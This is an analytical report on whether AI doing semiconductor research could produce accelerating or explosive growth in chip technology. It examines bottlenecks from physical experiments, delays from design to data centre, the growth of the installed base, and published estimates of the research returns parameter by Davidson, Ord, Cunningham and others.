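| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.46-fold | 16-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.50-fold | 63-fold |
| Unlimited | 2.5-fold | Unlimited |

The two models give nearly the same result when thinking doubles, but their results differ 25-fold when it increases a thousandfold. The models are hard to tell apart using past data because companies raised spending on engineers and experiments together. The difference appears only when one input grows much faster than the other, as would happen if AI did the thinking.

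The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the weighted product and 0.5 in the calculation with fixed physical time. At zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking, and thinking beyond what the available experiments need achieves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that in AI research, if computing for experiments and AI capability strongly depend on each other, a shortage of one reduces the value of the other, and a feedback loop that starts out strong can weaken.

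A ceiling of 2.5 would still allow large gains. In the earlier case with a β of 0.2 and a constant number of researchers, if AI made all research 2.5 times as fast, chips would become about 100 times better in 8 years instead of 20. But by then diminishing returns would have slowed progress to its original pace. More test wafers and pilot lines could sustain the faster pace for longer by letting companies run more projects at once, though each project would still have to wait for its own results.

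Real projects also do some of their thinking and physical work at the same time. If a project needs six months of thinking and four of physical work, and two of those months overlap, it takes eight months. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take four months, so the speedup is at most 2. The limit is higher for projects with less waiting. Wang describes a hypothetical chip project that spends 30% of its time on manufacturing and testing the finished chips, which limits the speedup to 3.3. With moderate assumptions about AI at every stage, Wang gets a speedup of 1.47.

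How companies divide their research budgets could eventually show which model is closer to the truth. Under the weighted-product model, they would keep spending 60% of those budgets on thinking, however cheap AI made it. If the share spent on physical work grew as thinking got cheaper, that would be evidence of a bottleneck.

### Simulation instead of experiments

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that the time spent on physical work can shrink. AI researchers could simulate more experiments, choose the remaining ones better and learn more from each. Halving the physical work in the example would raise the limit from 2.5 to 5, and cutting it by three-quarters would raise it to 10.

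Preventing design mistakes is the most promising way to shorten chip projects without speeding up the fab. Suppose every chip that fails on the first attempt needs one more production run, which delays it by 16 weeks. If better verification raised the first-attempt success rate from 14% to 50%, the average project would finish about six weeks sooner. So far, the vendors have reported faster checking but not fewer failed chips.

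Choosing tests more carefully could also save physical work. Wang describes a study at the chipmaker NXP, which ran 41 to 164 tests on each chip. The study proposed dropping 42–74% of the tests for some products. The share of time saved could be much smaller, since some tests take longer than others, and the study did not establish that the remaining tests would catch rare defects.

In materials research, a learned model can predict the forces between atoms far faster than a full quantum-mechanical calculation. According to Google DeepMind, the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make such models about four times faster both to train and to run. Schrödinger says its customers can screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. The company's examples are drugs, catalysts and materials in general, so this is only indirect evidence about chips.

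Simulation helps only to the extent that its predictions are right, as tests of AlphaChip show. Cheng and colleagues took 30 of its better layouts and compared the score that AlphaChip optimises with the results of a full design program. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 and 0.05 for two measures of timing. A better score was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the chip would run faster. AlphaChip's score only approximates another program's results. Predicting how a new material will behave after hundreds of manufacturing steps is much harder, and researchers need physical measurements to check the predictions.

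Screening also saves more laboratory work than time. If simulation narrows 100 candidate materials to ten, a company has 90 fewer to make and test. But if the company could have tested all 100 in parallel, it won't find the one that works any sooner, because that material still has to go through the same tests.

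## Fleet data: how long new chips take to raise total AI compute

A better chip design adds no computing power until a fab makes the chips and someone installs them. Better software can run on existing machines, as AlphaEvolve's improved job scheduling did at Google. According to Davidson and colleagues, the main delay in the software feedback loop is training a leading AI model, which takes roughly three months, and smaller changes such as fine-tuning take much less time. The chip loop is slower because the AI systems doing the research run on all installed chips, many of them older.

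### From design to data centre

The table follows a new AI processor that existing fabs can make.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design | A year or longer |
| First chips from the fab | 12–20 weeks |
| Corrected chips, which most projects seem to need | About 16 weeks |
| Wafers for volume production | About 12 weeks |
| Testing, packaging with memory and final assembly | About 10 weeks |

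These stages add up to about two years, roughly half of it after the design work. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip ships about 10 weeks after the fab completes its logic wafer, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Companies spend one to four weeks testing and cutting the wafer, then about eight weeks on packaging, assembly and final tests. They can save some time by overlapping stages, for example by ordering wafers for volume production before they finish testing the first chips.

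Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that installing chips takes additional time. Data-centre capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's records, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre took five and a half months to grow from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

A new generation of chips makes up most sales within a few quarters of shipping, but it can take much longer to make up most of the installed base. Blackwell chips first shipped in late 2024 and brought in nearly 70% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing in the quarter to April 2025, according to Epoch AI.

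### Two cases for the installed base

The installed base changes each year as follows:

compute next year = compute now + (chips produced × quality per chip) − compute retired

Suppose the industry makes 1 million AI chips a year and each lasts five years, so 5 million are in use. New chips then become twice as powerful. Each year, 1 million of them replace 1 million old ones, which adds as much computing power as 1 million old chips, or 20% of the original total. The total takes five years to double, because only then have all the old chips been replaced.

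If total compute triples every year, 5 million old-chip equivalents would normally grow to 15 million in a year, and two thirds of that total would be less than a year old. If chips made from the start of that year are twice as good, they add 20 million instead of 10 million. This brings the total to 25 million, 67% higher than it would otherwise have been.

| Time since chip quality doubled | Extra compute with constant production | Extra compute when the total triples yearly |
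|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 67% |
| 2 years | 40% | 89% |
| 3 years | 60% | 96% |
| 5 years | 100% | Almost 100% |

Half of the benefit arrives within eight months in the fast-growing case, but takes two and a half years with constant production.

### Growth of the installed base

The present is much closer to the fast-growing case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts AI chips delivered by early 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives 20.2 million for 31 March 2026. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. They also count delivered chips, some of which may not be installed yet.

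The table combines several of Epoch AI's growth estimates with the share of compute that each implies is under a year old, ignoring retirements.

| Compute measured | Period | Growth per year | Share under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major chip designers | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 70% |
| World total | 2025 | 3-fold | 67% |
| World total | Year to late 2026 | 2.6-fold | 62% |
| OpenAI | 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 75% |

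The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already existed, because Nvidia's AI revenue had been doubling about once a year. Total AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, so the industry adds as much as already exists in about nine months.

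### How long chips last

Epoch AI considers a service life of three to six years likely for AI chips. SpaceDaily reports that critics, including the investor Michael Burry, think two or three years is realistic, while Nvidia defends the industry's assumption of four to six. SpaceDaily also cites a Meta study in which 9% of AI processors failed per year.

Chips can also remain useful after they stop being suitable for the most demanding work. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards and found that developers last used them to train frontier models a median of 3.9 years after release (range 2.3 to 4.5 years). These figures describe how long a design stays competitive rather than how long an individual chip works.

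The dispute hardly affects the present total. Because computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than three years old would provide only 6% of it, and chips more than two years old 15%, even if all of them were still running. Epoch AI therefore doesn't subtract retirements from its totals.

Service life would matter much more if production stopped growing. If chips were replaced after two years instead of six, a doubling in chip quality would spread through the whole installed base three times as fast, but the industry would have only a third as many chips in use.

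### What happens when spending levels off

Most of the growth in AI compute comes from buying more chips rather than better ones. OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The electrical power of its computers rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Each year, therefore, electrical power roughly tripled, while computing power per watt improved by about a third.

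The whole industry shows a similar pattern. If operations per dollar improve by 30% a year and total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, spending on chips must roughly double every year. Growth this fast can't last, because ten more years of doubling would multiply spending about a thousandfold.

If chip purchases stopped growing tomorrow, growth in total compute would slow over several years. Assuming chips kept getting 30% better each year and lasted five years, total compute would still double in the first year, because the industry would keep buying at today's high rate. It would grow by about 50% in the third year and about 33% in the fifth, close to the rate at which chips improve.

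### An amended condition for acceleration

Without delays, progress on a fixed budget accelerates when r is above 1. The idea production function also gives a condition that allows for old chips, which is that the growth rate of chip technology (A) rises when S^λ grows faster than A^β, where S is research effort.

If AI systems do all the research and use a fixed share of installed compute, S grows as fast as installed compute, K. Progress therefore accelerates only while:

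λ × growth rate of K > β × growth rate of A

Dividing both sides by β and by the growth rate of K gives:

r > growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of K

The threshold is 1 when K and A grow at the same rate. Total compute (K) is now growing 2.6-fold a year and chip technology (A) 30% a year, or 96% and 26% in continuously compounded terms, which lowers the threshold to about 0.27. If AI already did all chip research, progress would accelerate even with low returns. That acceleration would last only while companies kept doubling their spending, so it would not show that the loop could sustain itself.

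On a fixed budget, old chips have the opposite effect. Suppose that chips have long improved by 26% a year and last five years, and that AI researchers suddenly double that rate to 52%. At first, most of the installed chips predate the speedup, so total compute takes five years to reach the new growth rate. The table uses continuously compounded rates and assumes that improvements reach new chips at once.

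| Years since the speed-up | Growth of chip technology | Growth of installed compute | r needed to accelerate further | r needed if the cognitive share is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 26% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 52% | 35% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 43% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 52% | 48% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 52% | 52% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Most measures of chip progress in the decade to 2014 gave an r between 2.3 and 3.8. With a cognitive share of 60%, progress would keep accelerating from the start if r were at the top of that range. If r were at the bottom, the old chips still in use would slow progress at first, and it would start accelerating again only in the second year.

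AI companies could avoid part of this delay by using more of their existing chips for semiconductor research. Raising the share of compute used for it from 1% to 10% would increase research effort tenfold without any new chips. Companies could make such a shift only once or twice, but that might be enough to get through the early years. Better AI software would also let the same chips run more AI researchers.

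### The adoption delay in Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress includes a separate delay between a chip's design and its commercial release. His best guess is one year. His alternatives are zero, for designs that existing production lines can make almost immediately, and 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a new fab.

The one-year figure, an average over improvements that do and don't need new fabs, seems somewhat optimistic. Even for a chip that existing fabs can make, the stages after design add up to about a year, although companies can overlap some of them. A delay of zero is too low for any new chip, since making the wafers alone takes about 12 weeks. The delay could also exceed 2.5 years if toolmakers had to build factories of their own before equipping the new fabs, a possibility Davidson accepts.

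The model includes no further delay after chips are released, but new chips take months or years to become a large part of the world's computing power. Davidson agrees that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

A fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. A one-year-old design is 23% worse than the latest one if chips improve by 30% a year, and 90% worse if they improve tenfold a year.

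### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the effect of such delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026. He shows that a fixed generation time rules out a vertical asymptote, a date at which growth would become infinite, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

A loop with a fixed generation time can go round only a finite number of times before any given date, and each round adds only a finite improvement, so chip technology cannot become infinite by that date. Suppose chip technology starts at 1 and each year's gain equals the square of its level at the start of the year. It then grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years, which is far faster than exponential growth but still finite. If the same rule applied continuously instead of once a year, chip technology would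 become infinite after exactly one year.

Growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, as it does in Solomonoff's example, where it halves each round. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time increases without limit, so growth never becomes infinite, however much each round adds.

The next table shows the accelerating case from growth theory with a one-year delay, λ = 1 and β = 0.2. Chip technology starts at 1. The number of AI researchers stays constant for the first year, then depends on the level of chip technology a year earlier.

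| Years | Chip technology without a delay | Chip technology with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 5 | Infinite after 4.7 years | 6.7 |
| 6 | – | 15 |
| 7 | – | 60 |
| 8 | – | 900 |

With the delay, ten doublings take about eight years instead of less than five. Progress still accelerates throughout, and in the last few years it is faster than any fab could plausibly match. The fixed delay removes the infinite end point. Slow replacement of old chips would not do this by itself, because new chips would soon be so much better that they provided almost all the computing power.

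Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes loops that take decades, such as developing a successor to EUV lithography, and others that take seconds, such as rewriting the software around an AI model. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. Making a wafer and packaging its chips currently takes about five months, not counting design or testing.

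If the generation time reached a lower limit and each round still improved the technology by the same percentage, growth would become exponential, at a fast rate. Ord considers this plausible. Progress would speed up while AI shortened the loop, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off near physical limits.

A falling doubling time is therefore not evidence that growth is heading for infinity. If a loop always takes a year but improves chips twofold in one round and 16-fold in a later one, the doubling time falls from a year to three months while the generation time stays at a year. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times so that outsiders could track them directly.

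*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research in general. In its model, a delay limits how fast small gains can amplify themselves but does not change the threshold at which they start to do so. In the chip equation, gains can grow at most r-fold per delay. Suppose that r is 3 and a discovery puts chips 1% ahead of their previous trend. If the full loop takes two years, that lead can grow to at most 3% in two years. With the half-year delay in Burtsev's main scenarios, it could reach almost 3% in six months and almost 9% in a year.

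## Published estimates of the returns parameter

Davidson's one-year adoption delay comes from a larger model that also contains an estimate of r for computing hardware. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. That estimate depends on how fast three quantities grow: spending on the largest AI training run, the efficiency of AI software, and the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys. Davidson needed r to forecast the last of these.

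### Davidson's estimate from operations per dollar

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson started from Bloom and colleagues' narrow count of research spending, which includes toolmakers. He extended it beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate and adjusted it for inflation. He then divided the continuously compounded growth rate of operations per dollar by that of cumulative research.

| Period | Growth in operations per dollar per year | Growth in cumulative research per year | r |
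|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson took the 5.2 for graphics processors as his central estimate of the current value of r. He thought r could be higher if returns went back to their long-run level, or lower if they had become worse than in 2008–2018. His model also lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits. He described the numbers behind his forecasts as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

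The table shows falling returns. Growth in operations per dollar dropped from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% a year in the following decade. Research also grew more slowly, but if r had stayed at 7.1, that slowdown in research would have reduced growth in operations per dollar only to 38% a year. Falling returns account for the rest of the drop, about two fifths of the total.

The estimate of r = 4.3 for 2008–2018 is based on only two measurements of operations per dollar. If the 2018 figure were wrong by a factor of two, r would be 3.0 or 5.5. The growth rate for graphics processors comes from a separate analysis by Epoch AI and is close to Epoch's later figure for AI chips.

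The research figures are a bigger problem because the narrow count omits much of chip design and grows more slowly than Bloom and colleagues' other counts, which raises r. Their baseline count grew about 2 percentage points a year faster between 1971 and 2014. If the gap was the same in recent years, switching to the baseline count would lower r for graphics processors from 5.2 to 3.8. Adjusting for wages instead of consumer prices would then raise it to about 4.4.

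The estimate would be lower still if it counted only research by AI chip designers. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Nvidia's research spending grew by 14% a year between 2005 and 2021, which would give an r of about 2. That value is too low for the whole industry, because TSMC, toolmakers and memory makers also improved Nvidia's chips. But Davidson suggests that research aimed at AI chips matters most over short periods, while broader fields such as materials science matter more over long ones. An r of 5.2 may therefore be too high for the next few years of design improvements.

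Transistor counts also gave an r of about 5. Both estimates use Bloom and colleagues' research data and share many of its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How quickly more research would take effect

Davidson expected companies and governments to increase chip research rapidly once they recognised how valuable AI could become. He guessed that annual research spending would then grow by 17% a year, up from about 5%. If cumulative research also grew by 17%, an r of 5.2 would make operations per dollar grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months.

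Cumulative research takes a long time to reach that growth rate, because decades of earlier work make up most of the total. In Davidson's calculation, cumulative research grows faster than 10% a year only after about eight years. Operations per dollar would improve by about 30% in the first year and, after three years, by about 44% a year.

The investment boom since 2022 is a poor test of this model because estimates of 30% to 49% a year for AI chips fit both the old trend and Davidson's gradual speed-up.

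Davidson worried that his forecast was too cautious because it left out a sudden jump in spending. AI researchers could suddenly increase research effort. If they raised annual research tenfold overnight, cumulative research would immediately start growing at about 50% a year instead of 5%, assuming they did not duplicate each other's work.

### From 5 to 3: the cognitive share

In their March 2025 research note, Davidson and colleagues used the hardware estimate to calculate r for the chip technology loop. They started from about 5 and reduced it to 3 to account for a cognitive share of 60%. A share of 49–73% would give an r between 2.5 and 3.7.

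The assumption that the share is constant is more doubtful than the 60% itself, because it puts no limit on what extra thinking can achieve. Davidson's 2023 model does include a limit, a guess that unlimited AI labour without more machines and equipment would make hardware research progress about 100 times as fast.

If the physical share is 40%, the guess of a hundredfold limit implies an elasticity of about 0.83 in the standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. That is between the weighted product, where the elasticity is 1, and the calculation with fixed physical time, where it is 0.5. The table shows how the effective cognitive share changes, which is the percentage by which research input rises when thinking increases by 1%.

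| Thinking compared with today | Effective cognitive share | r for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 60% | 3.0 |
| 10 times | 49% | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 37% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 27% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 times | 19% | Just under 1 |

The r of 3 therefore applies only while thinking is about as scarce as it is now. If AI systems supplied 100 times as much thinking as today's engineers do, r would start at 1.9. Acceleration would stop once thinking had increased about 8,000-fold, or about 80-fold if r for all inputs were 2.6 instead of 5. More pilot lines and test equipment would delay that point.

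### From 3 to 6: more capable AI

Better chips let developers both train more capable AI systems and run more of them. Davidson had estimated that each doubling of training compute produces one to two doublings of an AI system's useful output per operation. Davidson and colleagues used the lower figure, so each doubling of chip technology produces two doublings of useful thinking, one from running more AI and one from training better AI. This raises r from 3 to 6.

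This partly answers the objection that a million mediocre AI engineers might never invent a new kind of transistor, because developers with better chips would not be limited to mediocre engineers. The measure counts output per operation, so it also accounts for larger models needing more computation to run.

The gain from extra training compute doubles the final estimate of r, but its size is uncertain. The estimate assumes that developers keep retraining their systems as chips improve, and that more training makes AI better at chip research in particular. Training on text and simulations may help less with process development, where the missing knowledge is often held within companies or has to come from test wafers. If each doubling of training compute added only half a doubling of useful output, r would rise from 3 to 4.5, and if it added nothing, r would stay at 3.

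### From 6 to 4, and lower: falling returns and limits

Davidson and colleagues then lowered r from 6 to about 4 because researchers use up the easiest improvements first. This cut of one third is plausible given Davidson's earlier figures, in which r fell by 39% from 1970–2008 to 2008–2018, or by 27% if the graphics-processor estimate is used for the later period. The cut amounts to assuming one more decline of roughly the same proportion.

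They reduced their estimate further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but they did not say by how much. They concluded only that r was still likely to be "comfortably above 1".

The size of this last reduction depends on when a physical ceiling begins to slow progress. With room for a 200-fold improvement, the two ceiling models give an r of 4.9 and 2.6, compared with 5 without a ceiling. Reducing the estimate of 4 by the same proportions would give about 3.9 and 2.1. The lower figure may include some of the decline twice, because approaching a limit is one reason easy improvements run out.

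### The chain with weaker assumptions

The adjustments multiply together, so modest changes at several steps can produce a large change in the result. The table repeats the calculation with two sets of weaker assumptions. The middle column starts from the long-run trend for AI chips. The last column starts from progress since 2014 and assumes that research effort tripled. The last row halves r in all three cases to account for physical limits.

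| After allowing for | Published figures | Weaker | Much weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research inputs | 5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Cognitive share (60%, 60%, 49%) | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| More capable AI (×2, ×1.5, ×1) | 6 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Falling returns (one third lower) | 4 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Physical limits (half) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

With the published figures, r stays above 1 even after a severe reduction for limits, and it stays just above 1 under the weaker assumptions. In the last column, r drops below 1 only when returns fall further. The starting value of 2.6 in that column already reflects recent progress, so the later reductions may be too pessimistic.

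The published estimate of 4 for r is less secure than it appears, because two changes that aren't extreme would lower it to 1. The first, removing the gain from more capable AI, would halve r to 2, and the second would halve it again to account for physical limits.

### What the 65% probability covers

Davidson and colleagues put the probability that the chip technology loop alone would produce accelerating progress at very roughly 65%, which looks low for an r of 4. If the reduction for limits brought their central estimate down to 2, and the uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 65% chance that r exceeds 1 would imply a two-in-three chance that r is between about 0.3 and 12.

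The 65% makes more sense as an allowance for the whole approach being wrong, since the evidence on chips and research spending does not by itself justify such a wide range. For example, extra computing might not make AI much more intelligent, or extra intelligence might not help much with research. Neither problem would show up in the historical ratio of growth rates.

The probability does not account for regulation or other deliberate restraints, so the actual chance of acceleration is lower. The table gives the corresponding estimates for other loops.

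| Loops | Chance of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software alone | About 50% |
| Chip technology alone | About 65% |
| Chip production alone | About 80% |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| All three | About 90% |

The combined figures are based on the assumption that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 82.5%, which is higher than the 75% given for the two combined. With independence, the combined chance should be higher still, because two loops that are each too weak alone can reach the threshold jointly. The 75% figure is reasonable because AI that was poor at research would weaken both loops.

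For software, the note cites an r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Chip research therefore appears to have much higher returns than software research, although its improvements take longer to reach the AI systems doing the research.

### Research sectors that feed one another

In a 2026 working paper with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, Davidson replaced the separate loops with a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software gives chip companies more AI labour, and better chips let software companies run more AI researchers. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these links and the loop through the economy together outweigh diminishing returns.

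A simplified example with two sectors shows why partial automation can matter. Suppose that AI does all software research, that r for software is 0.8, and that chip companies have automated 5% of their research inputs. Suppose also that r for chips is 5 and that each sector combines its inputs as a weighted product. The combined strength is then:

1 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05

Software alone would not produce acceleration, but the small contribution from chips raises the total above the threshold of 1. The chip loop alone would contribute 0.25, far below that threshold.

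The working paper simulates a similar pattern of automation, with all software research and 5% of research in other sectors automated. It bases its parameters on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years.

This result is stronger evidence about software than about chips, because software is the only sector that AI takes over completely. The six-year date also shouldn't count as a forecast for hardware, because a fixed delay between designing and installing a chip rules out infinite growth.

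Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI keeps automating new tasks fast enough. Davidson's earlier model shows how this could work. The tasks people must still do limit output, and each newly automated task raises that limit. With his preferred setting, automating half of all tasks can increase output at most eightfold, while automating three quarters raises the limit to about 60-fold.

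This argument is hard to apply to chip research, because once AI took over design and verification, the remaining tasks would increasingly involve wafers, tools and prototypes.

### An elasticity below 1

Cunningham and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about semiconductors, but their elasticity of "well below 1" is 1 − β, which leaves out AI researchers. In their next model, they add a loop in which better technology improves AI and better AI speeds up research. Progress then accelerates on fixed outside inputs if:

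(1 − β) + strength of the loop through AI > 1

The loop through AI therefore has to be stronger than β. Their phrase "well below 1" covers industries that differ enormously in this respect.

| Technology | β | Elasticity without AI researchers | Loop through AI must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 7.2 | −6.2 | 7.2 |
| US economy (2020 journal version) | 3.1 | −2.1 | 3.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

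For chips, an elasticity of 0.8 is compatible with an r well above 1. If doubling chip technology doubles the amount of AI labour, λ is 1 and the cognitive share is 60%, the strength of the loop through AI is 0.6. Adding the elasticity of 0.8 gives a total of 1.4, so progress accelerates. Dividing 0.6 by the β of 0.2 gives an r of 3, the same as in the March 2025 note after adjusting for the cognitive share. With a λ of 0.5 and the same r, β would be 0.1 and the total 1.2, so progress would accelerate more gradually.

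The main disagreement is about how much AI currently contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They calculate that progress in AI algorithms would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. This is about 60% of the gain needed, though they find the gain per point has been rising recently.

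This calculation concerns AI research, where models mostly assist people, so it does not contradict an r of 3 or 4 for fully automated thinking in chip research. But it shows that high returns are not enough until AI can do a large part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues also reject mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, because diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent one.

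### The estimates compared

The published figures differ partly because some cover all research inputs and others cover only AI's contribution. The table lists them with their main assumptions.

| Source | Basis | Result for chips | Implication for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Transistors per chip, 1971–2014; all inputs | r of about 5, implied by β = 0.2 | They did not study the feedback loop |
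| *Takeoff speeds report* | Operations per dollar, 1970–2008; all inputs | r of 7.1 | Above the threshold |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Operations per dollar, 2008–2018; all inputs | r of 4.3 | Above the threshold |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Graphics processors, 2006–2022; all inputs | r of 5.2, falling towards 0 near physical limits | Above the threshold until limits approach |
| Davidson and colleagues (2025) | An r of 5, adjusted for cognitive share, more capable AI and falling returns | r of about 4, before a further reduction for limits | About 65% likely from this loop alone |
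| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Network of sectors; software research fully automated, 5% automation elsewhere | Chips are part of a wider network | Singularity within six years in a simulation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Bloom and colleagues' evidence, without AI researchers | Elasticity well below 1, or 0.8 if β = 0.2 | None without AI researchers; possible once AI does the research |
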